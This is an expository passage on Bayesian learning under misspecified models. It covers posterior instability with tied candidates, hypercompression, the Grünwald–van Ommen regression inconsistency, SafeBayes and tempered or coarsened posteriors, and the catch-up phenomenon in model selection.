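This learner gets steadily worse with more data. Its loss levels off at the plateau because, in most samples, the posterior eventually puts nearly all its weight on one candidate. The loss never rises above the plateau in this example.

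### A posterior that keeps changing sides

The random walk k returns to zero infinitely often, and between returns it reaches arbitrarily large values in both directions. The learner therefore alternates forever between near certainty of 3/4 and near certainty of 1/4. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works out the general case with candidates p and 1 − p, where the posterior probability of each candidate comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often and so never converges. The switches become rarer because the walk spends more and more of its time far from zero.

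The concentration theorem in Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) allows several members to tie as closest to the true density. The paper also gives an example in which the posterior does not converge to any distribution over the tied members. Later writers attach Berk's name to ties in general, as in the phrase "Berk's paradox" in the blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020). Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem also covers ties, and shows that the posterior concentrates near the set of closest members. Neither theorem determines how the posterior divides its weight within that set.

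Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, show that when two wrong models are equally good, the posterior probability of the first in large samples is close to 1 with probability one half and close to 0 otherwise, rather than near one half in every sample. A posterior probability of 0.999 for one of these models is therefore not evidence that it is the better one.

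Cosma Shalizi's *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives a version with normal distributions. The data come from an equal mixture of two normals with variance 1 and means −1 and +1. The learner's candidates are those two normals, with equal prior weight. The first forecast is again perfect, but later forecasts wander between the two candidates, each of which has a floor of 0.66 nats.

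Shalizi then gives the same data to a learner with a normal prior over all means. There is now a single closest member, with mean 0, and the floor drops to 0.16 nats. This posterior does converge, and the learner becomes certain that the data have variance 1 when they have variance 2. If the prior has variance 1, the first forecast is a normal with variance 2, only about 0.01 nats from the truth. Early averaging can therefore beat the closest member without a tie, although a tie makes the advantage last longer.

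### Near ties, and ties that do not matter

Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave the same way until n is large. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) compares candidates 0.42 and 0.6 for a fair coin. The 0.42 candidate is closer to the truth by 0.0074 nats per toss. After 1,000 tosses the expected log odds in its favour are 7.4, with a standard deviation of 11.5, and in 14.8 per cent of samples the worse candidate has a posterior probability above 0.99. Such overconfident errors happen in more than 1 per cent of samples for every n from 36 to 11,611.

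Yang and Zhu suggest that this explains why Bayesian methods in evolutionary biology often give a family tree of species a posterior probability near 1, even when different analyses favour conflicting trees. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions of DNA sequence. These analyses use the same simplified model of how sequences change for every competing tree, so all the trees may be wrong to a similar degree.

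Their classification also separates ties that affect forecasts from ties that do not. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and two hypotheses both assume the right variance but disagree about whether the mean is negative or positive. Over repeated large samples, the posterior probability of "negative" is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Yet the best member under either hypothesis has a mean approaching zero, so the two give almost the same forecast, averaging gains nothing, and the choice between them doesn't matter. Two normal models with an unknown mean and known variances of 4 and 0.387 also tie on these data, with a floor of 0.318 nats each, but their densities differ, and the posterior swings from one to the other as it does with the coins.

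The instability also affects decisions. Suppose the learner with the urn must bet repeatedly on red or blue. One of the tied urns favours blue and the other red, so the learner's preferred colour keeps changing for ever. Fudenberg and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions on the prior, that a learner's action can settle down only if it is a best choice under every tied closest member, leaving aside members that make identical predictions for that action. A bet on white would meet this condition.

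Huggins and Miller's remedy is to average the posterior over bootstrap samples, whereas the bootstrap prediction averages fitted members. When two models are tied and each resample is as large as the data set, the averaged probability of either model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples, so it is rarely extreme. When the data set has size n and the resamples have size M, with M/n going to zero and M/√n going to infinity, that probability tends to one half. For the fair coin, the expected loss is about 0.738 nats with full-size resamples and approaches 0.693, the loss of the true coin, with the smaller ones.

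The second result depends partly on symmetry. If the coin's probability of heads were 0.6 instead of 0.5, 3/4 would be the closer candidate and the averaged posterior would also move to it. This would leave a floor of 0.054 nats, even though putting 70 per cent on 3/4 and 30 per cent on 1/4 would give the true coin. Huggins and Miller aim for a stable choice between models, and they recommend M = n^0.95 as a default, which keeps the method only slightly more cautious than ordinary Bayes if one of the models is right.

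### A guarantee in one direction

A Bayesian learner may do better than the closest member, but in total it can never do much worse. Suppose the candidates form a list and candidate j has prior weight w_j. The bound of ln(1/w_j) on the learner's extra total loss does not require candidate j to be true, since the marginal likelihood is a weighted sum of all the likelihoods and is at least as large as any single term. It is also no larger than the largest likelihood. Therefore, for every sequence of data,

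total loss of the best candidate in hindsight ≤ total Bayes loss ≤ total loss of candidate j + ln(1/w_j).

Neither inequality requires independent draws. In the two-coin example, the learner's total log loss is at most 0.693 nats above that of whichever candidate did better, however many tosses there are.

With independent draws, one can take j to be the closest member. The expected total loss over n predictions is then at most nL* + ln(1/w), where w is that member's prior weight. The loss can therefore exceed the plateau for a while, and early losses below the plateau can offset later ones above it, but it cannot stay above by a fixed amount. With w = ½, for example, an excess of 0.01 nats at every step could last for at most 69 predictions. In a continuous family, the bound on the total excess grows with n, usually as (d/2) ln n or λ ln n, but the average excess still cannot stay above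 a fixed positive amount.

The bound has no counterpart from below, apart from the hull floor:

n × (entropy of q + hull floor) ≤ expected total Bayes loss ≤ nL* + ln(1/w).

For 100 tosses of the fair coin, the bounds on the Bayesian average's expected total log loss are 69.3 and 84.4 nats. The exact value is 79.9 nats, compared with 83.7 for either candidate alone.

### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen use the word hypercompression for a Bayes prediction whose log loss is substantially lower than that of the closest member. The name comes from data compression, where a forecaster's total log loss is the length of the code it could use to store the data. A hypercompressing learner could store the data in fewer bits than the best single member of its family.

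If the family contains q, averaging is unlikely to beat the best member by much. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true candidate never falls below δ times its prior weight. A candidate's posterior weight divided by its prior weight equals its likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood, so the probability that the learner's total loss is ever more than K nats lower than the true candidate's is at most e^(−K). For K = 10, that is less than 1 in 20,000.

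In the two-coin example, the learner beats the 3/4 coin by more than 10 nats in 46 per cent of samples of 10,000 tosses, although no member is closer to the true density than the 3/4 coin. A large lead over the member that should be best is therefore strong evidence of misspecification, at least when that member was chosen before seeing the data.

The left side of the guarantee limits how long hypercompression can last. A Bayesian learner never beats the member that fits the observed data best, so its expected lead over the closest member is at most the amount by which that best-fitting member overfits. In a regular family this amount is about tr(IJ⁻¹)/2, a constant. For the variance-1 normals and data of variance 3, it is 1.5 nats in total for any n, while the extra log loss from learning the mean grows as (1/2) ln n, so the lead eventually disappears.

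With two tied coins, the best candidate in hindsight gains from chance fluctuations in the random walk, and its lead grows as 0.438√n. In the ellipse example the lead grew as n^(1/3). In both cases the lead per observation goes to zero. It can stay well above zero as n grows only if the fit in hindsight improves in proportion to n, which requires a family that is very large relative to the sample, as in the regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen.

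A learner who cares only about log loss has no reason to object to hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen make this point, but they are also interested in other tasks. A mixture that predicts much better than any of its members must differ considerably from all of them, and the members may individually be poor. Before any tosses, the equal mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 has a loss of 0.693, and a member drawn from it has a loss of 0.837. The difference of 0.144 nats is the mixability gap, which is the Gibbs loss minus the Bayes loss at η = 1. A user who relies on a single member drawn from the posterior does not get this reduction in loss.

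### Choosing the weights for the mixture

The standard posterior gives up the advantage of averaging because it optimises a different quantity. Among all ways ρ of distributing weight over the family, it is the one that minimises

total training loss of the members, averaged over ρ, + D(ρ || prior).

The first term is the loss of the Gibbs prediction, which is the weighted average of the members' losses. Because this term grows with n and the second does not, the weight moves to the member with the lowest loss. The Bayes prediction has a lower loss than the average, and the minimisation does not include the difference, which Andrés Masegosa and others call the Jensen gap.

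In *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2020), Masegosa subtracts part of the gap from the objective. In the simplest version the correction for an observation x is

(variance of p(x|θ) under ρ) / (2 × largest value of p(x|θ)²),

which is never larger than the true gap. The new objective is therefore still an upper bound on the loss of the mixture, but it rewards members that disagree. Masegosa derives variational and ensemble methods from it, meaning methods that fit a simple distribution over parameters or a handful of separate parameter settings. In experiments with Bayesian neural networks, the resulting posteriors predicted better than the standard ones.

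In *PACm-Bayes*, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022) draw m members at random from ρ, average their densities, and train on the log loss of that average. With m = 1 this objective is the ordinary average of the members' losses, and as m grows it approaches the loss of the full mixture, but a larger m takes more computation. The paper proves generalisation bounds for the objective, and in its experiments the method gave better predictive distributions than ordinary Bayesian training.

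The table shows how much these objectives differ for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, when the candidate probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. It gives the weights that optimize each objective with unlimited data, when the penalty for moving away from the prior no longer matters.

| Quantity minimised | Weight on 3/4 | Forecast | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of members (standard Bayes) | 1 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
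| Average loss minus Masegosa's correction | 0.994 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Loss of the average of two drawn members | 0.882 | 0.691 | 0.692 |
| Loss of the full mixture | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.673 |

Masegosa's simplest correction barely changes the weights in this example because it underestimates the gap and the two candidates differ clearly in loss. When the coin is fair, the candidates have equal losses, so the correction alone determines the weights, and it correctly gives each candidate one half. For the 0.6 coin, averaging two drawn members is enough to remove about two thirds of the avoidable loss.

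A simple change to Bayes' rule can also make the forecast converge to the closest mixture in the convex hull of the candidates. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) study a learner who moves only part of the way from the current belief to the Bayesian update, and a smaller part each time, such as 1/n at the nth observation. They prove that the forecast converges this way when there are finitely many candidates and outcomes.

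The 0.6 coin shows why. The expected Bayesian update multiplies the weight of 3/4 by

0.6 × (0.75/f) + 0.4 × (0.25/(1 − f)),

where f is the current forecast of heads. This factor is 1.1 at f = 0.5, exactly 1 at f = 0.6 and 0.976 at f = 0.7, so on average the belief drifts towards the weights that make the forecast right. A standard Bayesian learner is subject to the same expected drift, but its full-sized steps are so noisy that they carry it away to one candidate. With small steps the noise averages out. The steps must not shrink too fast either, because their sum has to be infinite for the learner to reach the target from any starting point. If the steps stay at a small constant size, the belief never settles, but it spends most of its time near the closest mixture.

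Bervoets and colleagues give a causal example. Diet affects sleep, and both affect health, but the agent assumes that diet and sleep are independent, so all its candidates are wrong. Diet and sleep can still be dependent in a mixture of these candidates, and with enough candidates the conservative learner's forecast approaches the true joint distribution. The standard Bayesian learner instead settles on the closest distribution in which diet and sleep are independent.

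*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* by McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), the most recent proposal in this line, defines a posterior that minimises the loss of the full mixture plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The mixture's loss approaches that of the best mixture at a rate of about 1/√n. The posterior concentrates on the true parameter if the family contains q, as an ordinary posterior does, but stays spread out if a mixture beats every member. The usual samplers do not apply because the loss of a mixture depends on all its members jointly. The paper instead uses an algorithm that moves many parameter values at once, each influenced by the rest.

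### Weights that no longer estimate θ*

All of these methods change what a posterior means. With the 0.6 coin and unlimited data, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are the proportions in which to mix the two candidates, not degrees of belief about which one is closer to q. The closer candidate is 3/4 beyond any reasonable doubt, but a learner who read the weights as degrees of belief would conclude that the evidence for it was weak.

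This problem has practical consequences when variance-1 normals are fitted to data of variance 3. The best mixture spreads the means normally around μ with variance 2, so the central 95 per cent of the weight runs from μ − 2.77 to μ + 2.77 even after a million observations, when the sample average gives μ to within about 0.003. That interval would be of little use to someone who needs the mean, for instance to compare two treatments. The standard posterior is too narrow, but only by a factor of √3.

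The optimal weights need not be unique. If the candidates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and the coin is fair, putting all the weight on 0.5 gives the same forecast as splitting it equally between 0.25 and 0.75, and so does any blend of these two weightings. Bervoets and colleagues allow for this by proving convergence to the set of optimal weights instead of to a single point.

Whether this remaining spread over members is a defect depends on the learner's purpose. Bervoets and colleagues distinguish a learner who wants the distribution of future data, such as an insurer forecasting losses, from one who uses the data only to learn about an unknown θ. The first wants the closest mixture. The second needs θ*, which a conservative update may never identify, even if its forecasts become perfect. McLatchie and colleagues answer this objection by treating the spread as a measure of misspecification, since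 it would vanish if the family contained the true density. This works for the normals when the data have variance 3. When the data have variance 1/3, no mixture beats the closest member, so the spread would vanish even though that member's divergence from the true density is 0.216 nats.

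## Experiments in which Bayes misses the closest member, and the proposed repairs

The fair-coin learner mixed two equally good candidates, so relying on either one did not increase its loss. In regression with many inputs, by contrast, the posterior can favour members far worse than the closest one. Their average still has a low log loss, but it predicts badly in squared error, the measure most users of regression care about.

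### Half the data at the origin

Grünwald and van Ommen published their regression experiments in a 2014 preprint and, in shorter form, in the journal *Bayesian Analysis* in 2017. In the simplest version, a fair coin decides how each data point is generated. After heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ₀². After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The learner fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and averages over the degrees, assuming normal noise with the same variance at every x.

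The true regression function is zero, and all of these models contain it. The family is wrong only in assuming constant variance. Its closest member is the zero function with variance σ₀²/2, the average of the variances at the two types of point, and the prior gives the degree-0 model substantial weight. But after 100 points, about 50 of them at the origin, the posterior average curve is close to zero at x = 0 and far from zero at most other x.

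The main experiment replaces the polynomials with 50 independent standard normal inputs. Model p uses the first p of them, and y is 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) plus noise. In the well-specified version, the noise variance is 0.025 at every point. In the misspecified version, half the points are easy, with all inputs and y equal to zero, and the other half have noise variance 0.05. In both versions, the closest member has the four true coefficients and variance 0.025. Its expected squared error, also 0.025, is the lowest any predictor can achieve.

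In the well-specified version, standard Bayes did very well. With the easy points, the posterior moved to increasingly large models as data arrived. Up to n = 100, the squared error averaged over all predictions so far was about three times that of the closest member. The learner also underestimated its errors. Bayes recovered at larger n, but recovery took much more data when the learner could use up to 100 inputs instead of 50. The extra 50 inputs made almost no difference in the well-specified version.

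Uniform inputs, polynomials and centred data gave the same result. When the easy points had a small variance of their own, the effect remained but was smaller. One prior on the coefficients, from the literature on model averaging, worked well with 50 per cent easy points but failed when that share rose further. Fixing the noise variance well above 0.025 also prevented the problem. The non-Bayesian selection methods AIC, BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) and cross-validation also had severe difficulties with these data.

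### Why easy points favour large models

The marginal likelihood explains the shift to large models. With the priors of the main experiment, the marginal likelihood of a model with input matrix X is proportional to

det(I + XXᵀ)^(−1/2) × (0.05 + S)^(−(n/2 + 1)),

where I is here the identity matrix and S is a residual sum of squares that includes a penalty for large coefficients. The first factor penalises large models and the second rewards a good fit. Apart from a small effect on the intercept, an easy point changes neither the determinant nor S, because its inputs and its y are all zero. It only raises n. Adding as many easy points as there are noisy ones therefore almost doubles the exponent on the fit and leaves the penalty as it was.

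The table compares a model with 50 inputs and one with no inputs when the true function is zero and the noisy points have variance 0.05. The entries are approximate averages over samples, in nats.

| Noisy points | Easy points | Gain in fit from 50 inputs | Penalty for 50 inputs | Favoured model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 79 | No inputs, by 29 |
| 50 | 50 | 98 | 79 | 50 inputs, by 19 |
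| 100 | 100 | 68 | 108 | No inputs, by 40 |

Single samples differ from these averages by about 15 nats. The prior on the number of inputs favours the empty model by about 7 nats, too little to change the result in the middle row. As the last row shows, Bayes recovers because, once there are clearly more noisy points than inputs, the large model can no longer fit the noise closely enough to offset the penalty for its size.

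### Low log loss from bad members

The average over a large model's members has a low log loss, though the members do not predict well individually, because the width of the averaged forecast varies with the inputs. In a linear model with noise variance σ², the variance of the Bayes prediction at input x is roughly σ² plus the variance of the uncertain coefficients' contribution at x. That contribution vanishes at the origin, apart from the intercept, so the forecast is narrow there and wide elsewhere. The spread of the data also varies in this way, while each member has the same variance at every input.

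Suppose the posterior favours members with σ² = 0.005, the scatter of their coefficients adds a variance of 0.095 at each noisy point, and their average function has a mean squared error of 0.05 there. The table treats the Bayes prediction as a normal distribution. Some losses are negative because the densities exceed 1.

| Prediction | Log loss at easy points | Log loss at noisy points | Average log loss | Expected squared error |
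|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest member | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Bayes prediction | −1.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.050 |
| One member drawn from the posterior | −1.73 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 0.098 |

The Bayes prediction has twice the squared error of the closest member but a log loss 0.3 nats lower. Among single members with the same σ², a lower log loss means a lower squared error, but the Bayes prediction is a mixture unlike any of them. Grünwald and van Ommen observed this advantage in log loss, called hypercompression. In one run, the Bayes learner's total log loss was more than 30 nats below the closest member's at about n = 90, and the advantage stopped growing at about n = 100.

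The loss has no finite floor here, because the easy points have no noise, so a narrower forecast at the origin always lowers the loss. The plateau is still finite, at −0.43 nats.

### One large model instead of many

In a second experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen kept only the model with all 50 inputs. This is Bayesian ridge regression, in which a normal prior shrinks every coefficient towards zero. The posterior eventually concentrates on the closest member, but its centre predicts badly when n is below about 300, according to *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*.

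This is weaker evidence that misspecification harms Bayes than the model-averaging result is. The posterior mean of the coefficients does not depend on σ², and the easy points affect only the intercept, so the fitted function is almost the same as one fitted to the noisy points alone. By direct calculation, its squared error is about 1.5 times the minimum at n = 300 and 1.1 times at n = 1,000. A well-specified ridge model with half as many observations has the same expected error. The authors found that a smaller learning rate also helped in the well-specified ridge experiment, and they traced this to a prior scaled for coefficients much larger than the true ones.

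Misspecification does more damage when the learner has to choose how strongly to shrink. Empirical Bayes, a common method, picks the strength that maximises the marginal likelihood. It performed best of all the methods in the well-specified ridge experiment, but when the data included the easy points, it shrank far too little and failed.

### The condition that fails

With a finite number of inputs, the theory predicts recovery. Grünwald and van Ommen note that finitely many small Hellinger balls then cover the family, so De Blasi and Walker's theorem guarantees concentration. If the number of inputs is unlimited, finitely many small balls cannot cover the family, and they report in the 2017 version that it violates De Blasi and Walker's conditions, which are among the weakest known to guarantee concentration.

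The theorem requires the prior weights to have a finite sum when raised to a power below 1. The prior on the number of inputs p fails this condition. Its weights are proportional to 1/((p + 2) ln²(p + 2)), which have a finite sum, but the sum is infinite when they are raised to any power below 1.

A failed sufficient condition does not prove that the posterior misses θ* forever. The authors say their experiments strongly suggest that it does, because the sample size at which Bayes recovers grows with the number of inputs. If one of the finite models were correct, an unlimited number of inputs would not cause this problem.

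### A proof for classification

Peter Grünwald and John Langford had already proved inconsistency for a classification problem in a 2007 paper. That problem also has easy points, and the learner has infinitely many candidate classifiers. The posterior puts most of its weight on bad candidates at every sample size, though on different ones as the sample grows.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose every classifier is right on the easy half of the cases. On the hard half, classifier 0 is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and classifiers 1, 2, 3 and so on guess at random, independently of one another. Overall, classifier 0 has an error rate of 20 per cent and the rest have 25 per cent. The learner must also learn each classifier's error rate, and the prior weight of classifier k falls only slightly faster than 1/k.

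After n cases, about one in 2^(n/2) of the guessing classifiers has been right every time. The first such classifier has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−n/2), which adds a penalty of (n/2) ln 2, or 0.347n nats. Its log loss on the data is close to zero. Classifier 0 has a total log loss of about 0.500n nats, the entropy of a 20 per cent error rate, so the lucky classifier's total is lower by about 0.153n nats. The lucky classifier still guesses at random on the next hard case, and if it is wrong, the posterior moves to others that have been right every time.

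The average of the lucky classifiers is certain on easy cases and close to 50:50 on hard ones. Its log loss is 0.347 nats per case, lower than classifier 0's 0.500, but its error rate stays at 25 per cent.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the classification setting very artificial. It requires infinitely many useless candidates whose prior weights fall slowly. The regression setting is more natural, but the evidence for permanent failure there comes only from experiments.

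### How serious the failure is

Grünwald and van Ommen themselves give much of the argument against being alarmed by this failure. Bayes still achieves good log loss, so the failure matters only to users who want the regression function or an accurate estimate of its error.

An obvious fix would also be to give the origin its own noise variance. The marginal likelihood would then split into one factor for the easy points and one for the rest, and the comparison for the noisy points would match the first row of the earlier table, which favors the small model by 29 nats. The authors concede that anyone who looked at the data would probably have chosen a different model, but they reply that less visible variation in the noise might do similar damage in real data.

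The evidence on real data is limited and mixed. The preprint mentions a 2013 master's thesis by L. Jansen, in which standard Bayes somewhat outperformed a method with a learned η on most of several real data sets. It adds that this method was a hybrid that also did poorly on the preprint's own data, so the test was inconclusive. The 2017 version cites a 2016 thesis by Rianne de Heide, who studied daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. On both data sets the noise appeared to vary, standard Bayes overfitted, and a smaller learning rate gave substantially better results.

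### Why a smaller learning rate can help

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1. Their argument uses a second family. For each member p(x|θ), define the function

q(x) × [p(x|θ) / p(x|θ*)]^η.

At θ = θ*, this function equals q. If its integral is at most 1 for every θ, one can treat any shortfall as the probability of an extra outcome that never occurs, which makes the functions a proper model family that contains q. Standard Bayes on this new family gives the same posterior as learning rate η on the old one, because the factors q(x) and p(x|θ*) cancel. Because q is in the new family, no mixture of its members can beat it, and averaging bad members therefore gains nothing. However, the posterior approaches θ* more slowly, by a factor of about 1/η.

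The integral is the expected value of (p/p*)^η under q, the quantity that also decides whether the concentration proofs work. In the regression example, consider members that share the closest member's variance of 0.025 but whose functions differ from it by t at a noisy point. For such a point the expected value is

exp[(t²/0.025) × (η² − η/2)],

which is at most 1 when η ≤ ½. For these members, the critical learning rate is one half. Members with extremely small variances exceed the limit for any positive η, because the easy points have no noise. Grünwald and van Ommen note that their argument needs modification when no positive η works for every member.

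A learning rate only just below 1 is enough for a different purpose. Kruijer and van der Vaart (2013), in *Analyzing posteriors by the information inequality*, study families that contain q. Suppose the members with divergence below ε² have prior probability at least exp(−cnε²). They show that the expected squared Hellinger distance from q, averaged over the posterior, is then at most

ε² (η + c) / min(η, 1 − η)

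for every η below 1. No condition on the size of the family is necessary. The bound grows without limit as η approaches 1, and standard Bayes needs an additional condition, such as a limit on the number of covering sets. In the misspecified regression, η = 0.9 would avoid that technical problem but would still be above the critical value.

### SafeBayes

The critical value depends on q, so the learner has to estimate η from data. SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, does this by sequential prediction.

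1. Choose a grid of learning rates. The main experiment used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25 values.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before observation i, compute the posterior with learning rate η from the first i − 1 observations.
3. Record the Gibbs loss of that posterior on observation i.
4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

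The learner then uses the posterior with the chosen η on all the data.

Step 3 has to use the Gibbs loss. If it used the log loss of the Bayes prediction instead, the mixture's low loss would lead the method to choose η close to 1, where the problem is worst. A posterior full of bad members has a high Gibbs loss, 8.0 nats in the example. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single member whose parameters are the posterior means. Because this member is in the family, its expected loss cannot fall below the plateau.

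In the polynomial illustration, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the true function. Most runs of the main experiment at n = 100 also gave a value close to 0.4. Grünwald and van Ommen measured a version of the mixability gap that applies to any η and found that it rose sharply at η = 0.5. This agrees with the critical value calculated above.

Both versions of SafeBayes found the four-input model quickly. They needed about twice as many observations as in the well-specified experiment to reach the same squared error, as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. Extra inputs hardly affected them. In the well-specified experiment, they did slightly worse than standard Bayes. In the ridge experiments, the version based on posterior means had the lower squared error but overestimated its errors, while the version based on the Gibbs loss estimated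 its errors more accurately.

The theoretical support for SafeBayes is incomplete. Grünwald's 2012 proof assumes that the ratio between any two members' densities is bounded, which is false for normal densities. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes up to n, whereas the learner would normally use only the last one. Grünwald and van Ommen call it a leap of faith to trust SafeBayes beyond these conditions. The chosen η also depends on the order of the data, even when that order has no meaning. No value of η helps if the prior puts too little weight near the closest member, or if the closest member is a poor choice for the user's task.

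### Different goals, different learning rates

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) surveys methods for choosing the learning rate η and attributes their differences to their different goals. Some methods match the coverage of credible intervals or the large-sample covariance of the estimate. Others, including SafeBayes, score predictions on data that the posterior has not yet used.

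The paper's own proposal is to hold out some data, put a prior on η, and score the held-out data in one of two ways. The product score multiplies the densities that the Bayes prediction assigns to each held-out observation, so it rewards good forecasts. The pooled score uses the joint density of all the held-out data. With many held-out observations, this becomes proportional to the posterior density at θ*, so it rewards a posterior that covers θ*. In the paper's experiments, the resulting posteriors beat standard Bayes on simulated test data and gave optimal or near-optimal settings in a large text-analysis problem.

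Under the product score, the learner becomes certain which η predicts best as held-out data accumulate. Under the pooled score, some uncertainty about η remains even with unlimited held-out data, because those data can only determine the position of θ*, and a single point is weak evidence about how wide a posterior should be.

The goals can lead to very different answers. The table uses the earlier example of normal densities with variance 1, a flat prior, data with variance 3 and n = 100.

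| Method | What it aims for | η |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | A good single member | 1 |
| Matching the covariance of the estimate | Correct coverage of θ* | 1/3 |
| Pooled score, averaged over samples | High posterior density at θ* | 1/3 |
| Product score | A good Bayes prediction | about 0.005 |

SafeBayes returns η = 1 because a smaller η spreads the posterior, which raises the Gibbs loss. The posterior stays centred on the sample mean, which is a good estimate, but its credible interval remains too narrow. SafeBayes protects the learner against bad members of the family but does not correct the width of the posterior.

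In large samples, forecasts become insensitive to the choice of η, as long as it is bounded. In the normal example with n = 10,000, changing η from 1 to 0.1 lowers the expected loss by less than 0.001 nats, against a floor of 0.451. The survey concerns a fixed, limited training set, where the choice can matter more. The regression failure also occurs with limited data, when the number of noisy points is close to the number of inputs.

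### Coarsened posteriors

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a different reason for lowering η in a 2019 paper. Standard Bayes conditions on the event that the model generated exactly the observed data. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the weaker event that the model generated data whose distribution is close to the observed one. If closeness is measured by KL divergence and the allowed distance has an exponential prior with rate α, the result is approximately a posterior with learning rate

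η = α / (α + n).

The data then count as nα/(α + n) observations, which is never more than α. With α = 100, a sample of 100 counts as 50, and a sample of 10,000 counts as 99. The posterior therefore stops narrowing and does not concentrate on θ*.

The coarsened posterior is useful when a family is nearly right and the sample is very large. Suppose a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, and a learner compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias under a uniform prior. After 100,000 tosses, 51,000 of them heads, standard Bayes favours the unknown bias by about 1.9 million to 1. With α = 1,000, the coarsened posterior favours the fair coin by about 20 to 1. That result suits a user who regards a one-point bias as a defect of the data, but not a casino, which would want to detect a bias of that size.

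The user must choose α, which expresses how much misspecification to tolerate. In the regression with 100 points, any α below about 67 would bring η below 0.4. However, the formula does not detect the easy points, and the same α would also slow learning in a correct family.

### Updating only part of the way

All these methods keep Bayes' rule but give the data less weight, whereas the conservative rule of Bervoets and colleagues moves only part of the way towards each Bayesian update.

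The two approaches lead to different forecasts. With the 0.6 coin and candidates ¼ and ¾, the expected log odds in favour of ¾ grow by 0.22 nats per toss under standard Bayes and by 0.09 with η = 0.4, so the learner eventually forecasts 0.75 in both cases. Partial updating leads to the correct forecast of 0.6, a permanent gain of 0.054 nats per toss over forecasting 0.75.

The convergence theorem for partial updating does not cover the regression problem, which has infinitely many candidates and outcomes, but the method's target would still be sensible there. In the pure-noise version of the main experiment, reversing the sign of every coefficient leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Averaging any mixture with its sign-reversed copy therefore cannot raise the expected log loss, and the averaged mixture predicts a mean of zero everywhere, which is the true regression function. The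 large squared error comes from the mixture that standard Bayes reaches after fitting the noise in a limited sample.

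## Larger families, lower floors and measured learning curves

Partial updating and smaller learning rates change how a learner uses its current model family. The learner can also switch to a larger family, which usually has a lower floor but takes more data to learn.

### Two families, two crossing points

Suppose family A has 2 parameters and a floor of 0.05 nats, and family B has 20 parameters and a floor of 0.001. If both are regular, their Bayes predictions have expected losses above the entropy of q of about

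A: 0.05 + 1/n, B: 0.001 + 10/n.

These are equal when 9/n = 0.049, which is at about 184 observations. With less data, A predicts better because its estimation error is smaller. With more data, B predicts better.

The marginal likelihood ranks models by their total loss so far. Summing the one-step losses gives about 0.05n + ln n for A and 0.001n + 10 ln n for B, ignoring constants that depend on the priors. These totals don't become equal until about 1,320 observations.

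| Observations, n | Loss of A above entropy | Loss of B above entropy | A's lead in total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 32.8 |
| 184 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 37.9 |
| 500 | 0.052 | 0.021 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 13.2 |
| 1,320 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.050 | 0.004 | −74.9 |

At 500 observations B already predicts the next observation better by 0.031 nats, yet the posterior odds still favour A by about e³¹ to 1. Near the second crossing B gains about 0.042 nats per observation, so each nat of omitted constant moves the crossing by only about 24 observations. Prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of A would delay it by about 55.

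### The catch-up phenomenon

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008; journal version 2012), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this lag the catch-up phenomenon. They predict the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models: a first-order Markov chain, which predicts each character from the one before it, and a second-order chain, which uses the previous two. English text follows neither model, so both families are misspecified. With an alphabet of 50 characters, the first-order chain would have 2,450 free probabilities and the second-order chain 122,500.

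The first-order chain predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. The second-order chain then predicts better by about 0.19 bits per character on average, but it doesn't catch up until about character 310,000. Over those 210,000 characters, a Bayesian average of the two chains still predicts almost exactly as the first-order chain does.

Bayes' rule is working correctly here. It weights the chains by how well each has predicted the whole text so far, and a prior over models assumes that one of them is the right choice at every sample size. Van Erven and colleagues instead put the prior on sequences of models, such as "use A for the first 184 observations and B from then on". B still learns from the first 184 observations, so it does not start from scratch at the switch. The switch distribution is the Bayesian average over all these sequences,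 with any number of switches.

For the two families above, take a prior that gives m − 1 switches probability 2^(−m), chooses each model with probability ½, and places a switch at observation t with probability 1/(t(t + 1)). The sequence with one switch at 184 then has prior probability 1/544,640, so by the usual argument the switch distribution's total loss exceeds that sequence's total by at most 13.2 nats. At 1,320 observations the totals above the entropy are:

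- A alone, B alone, or their Bayesian average: about 73 nats
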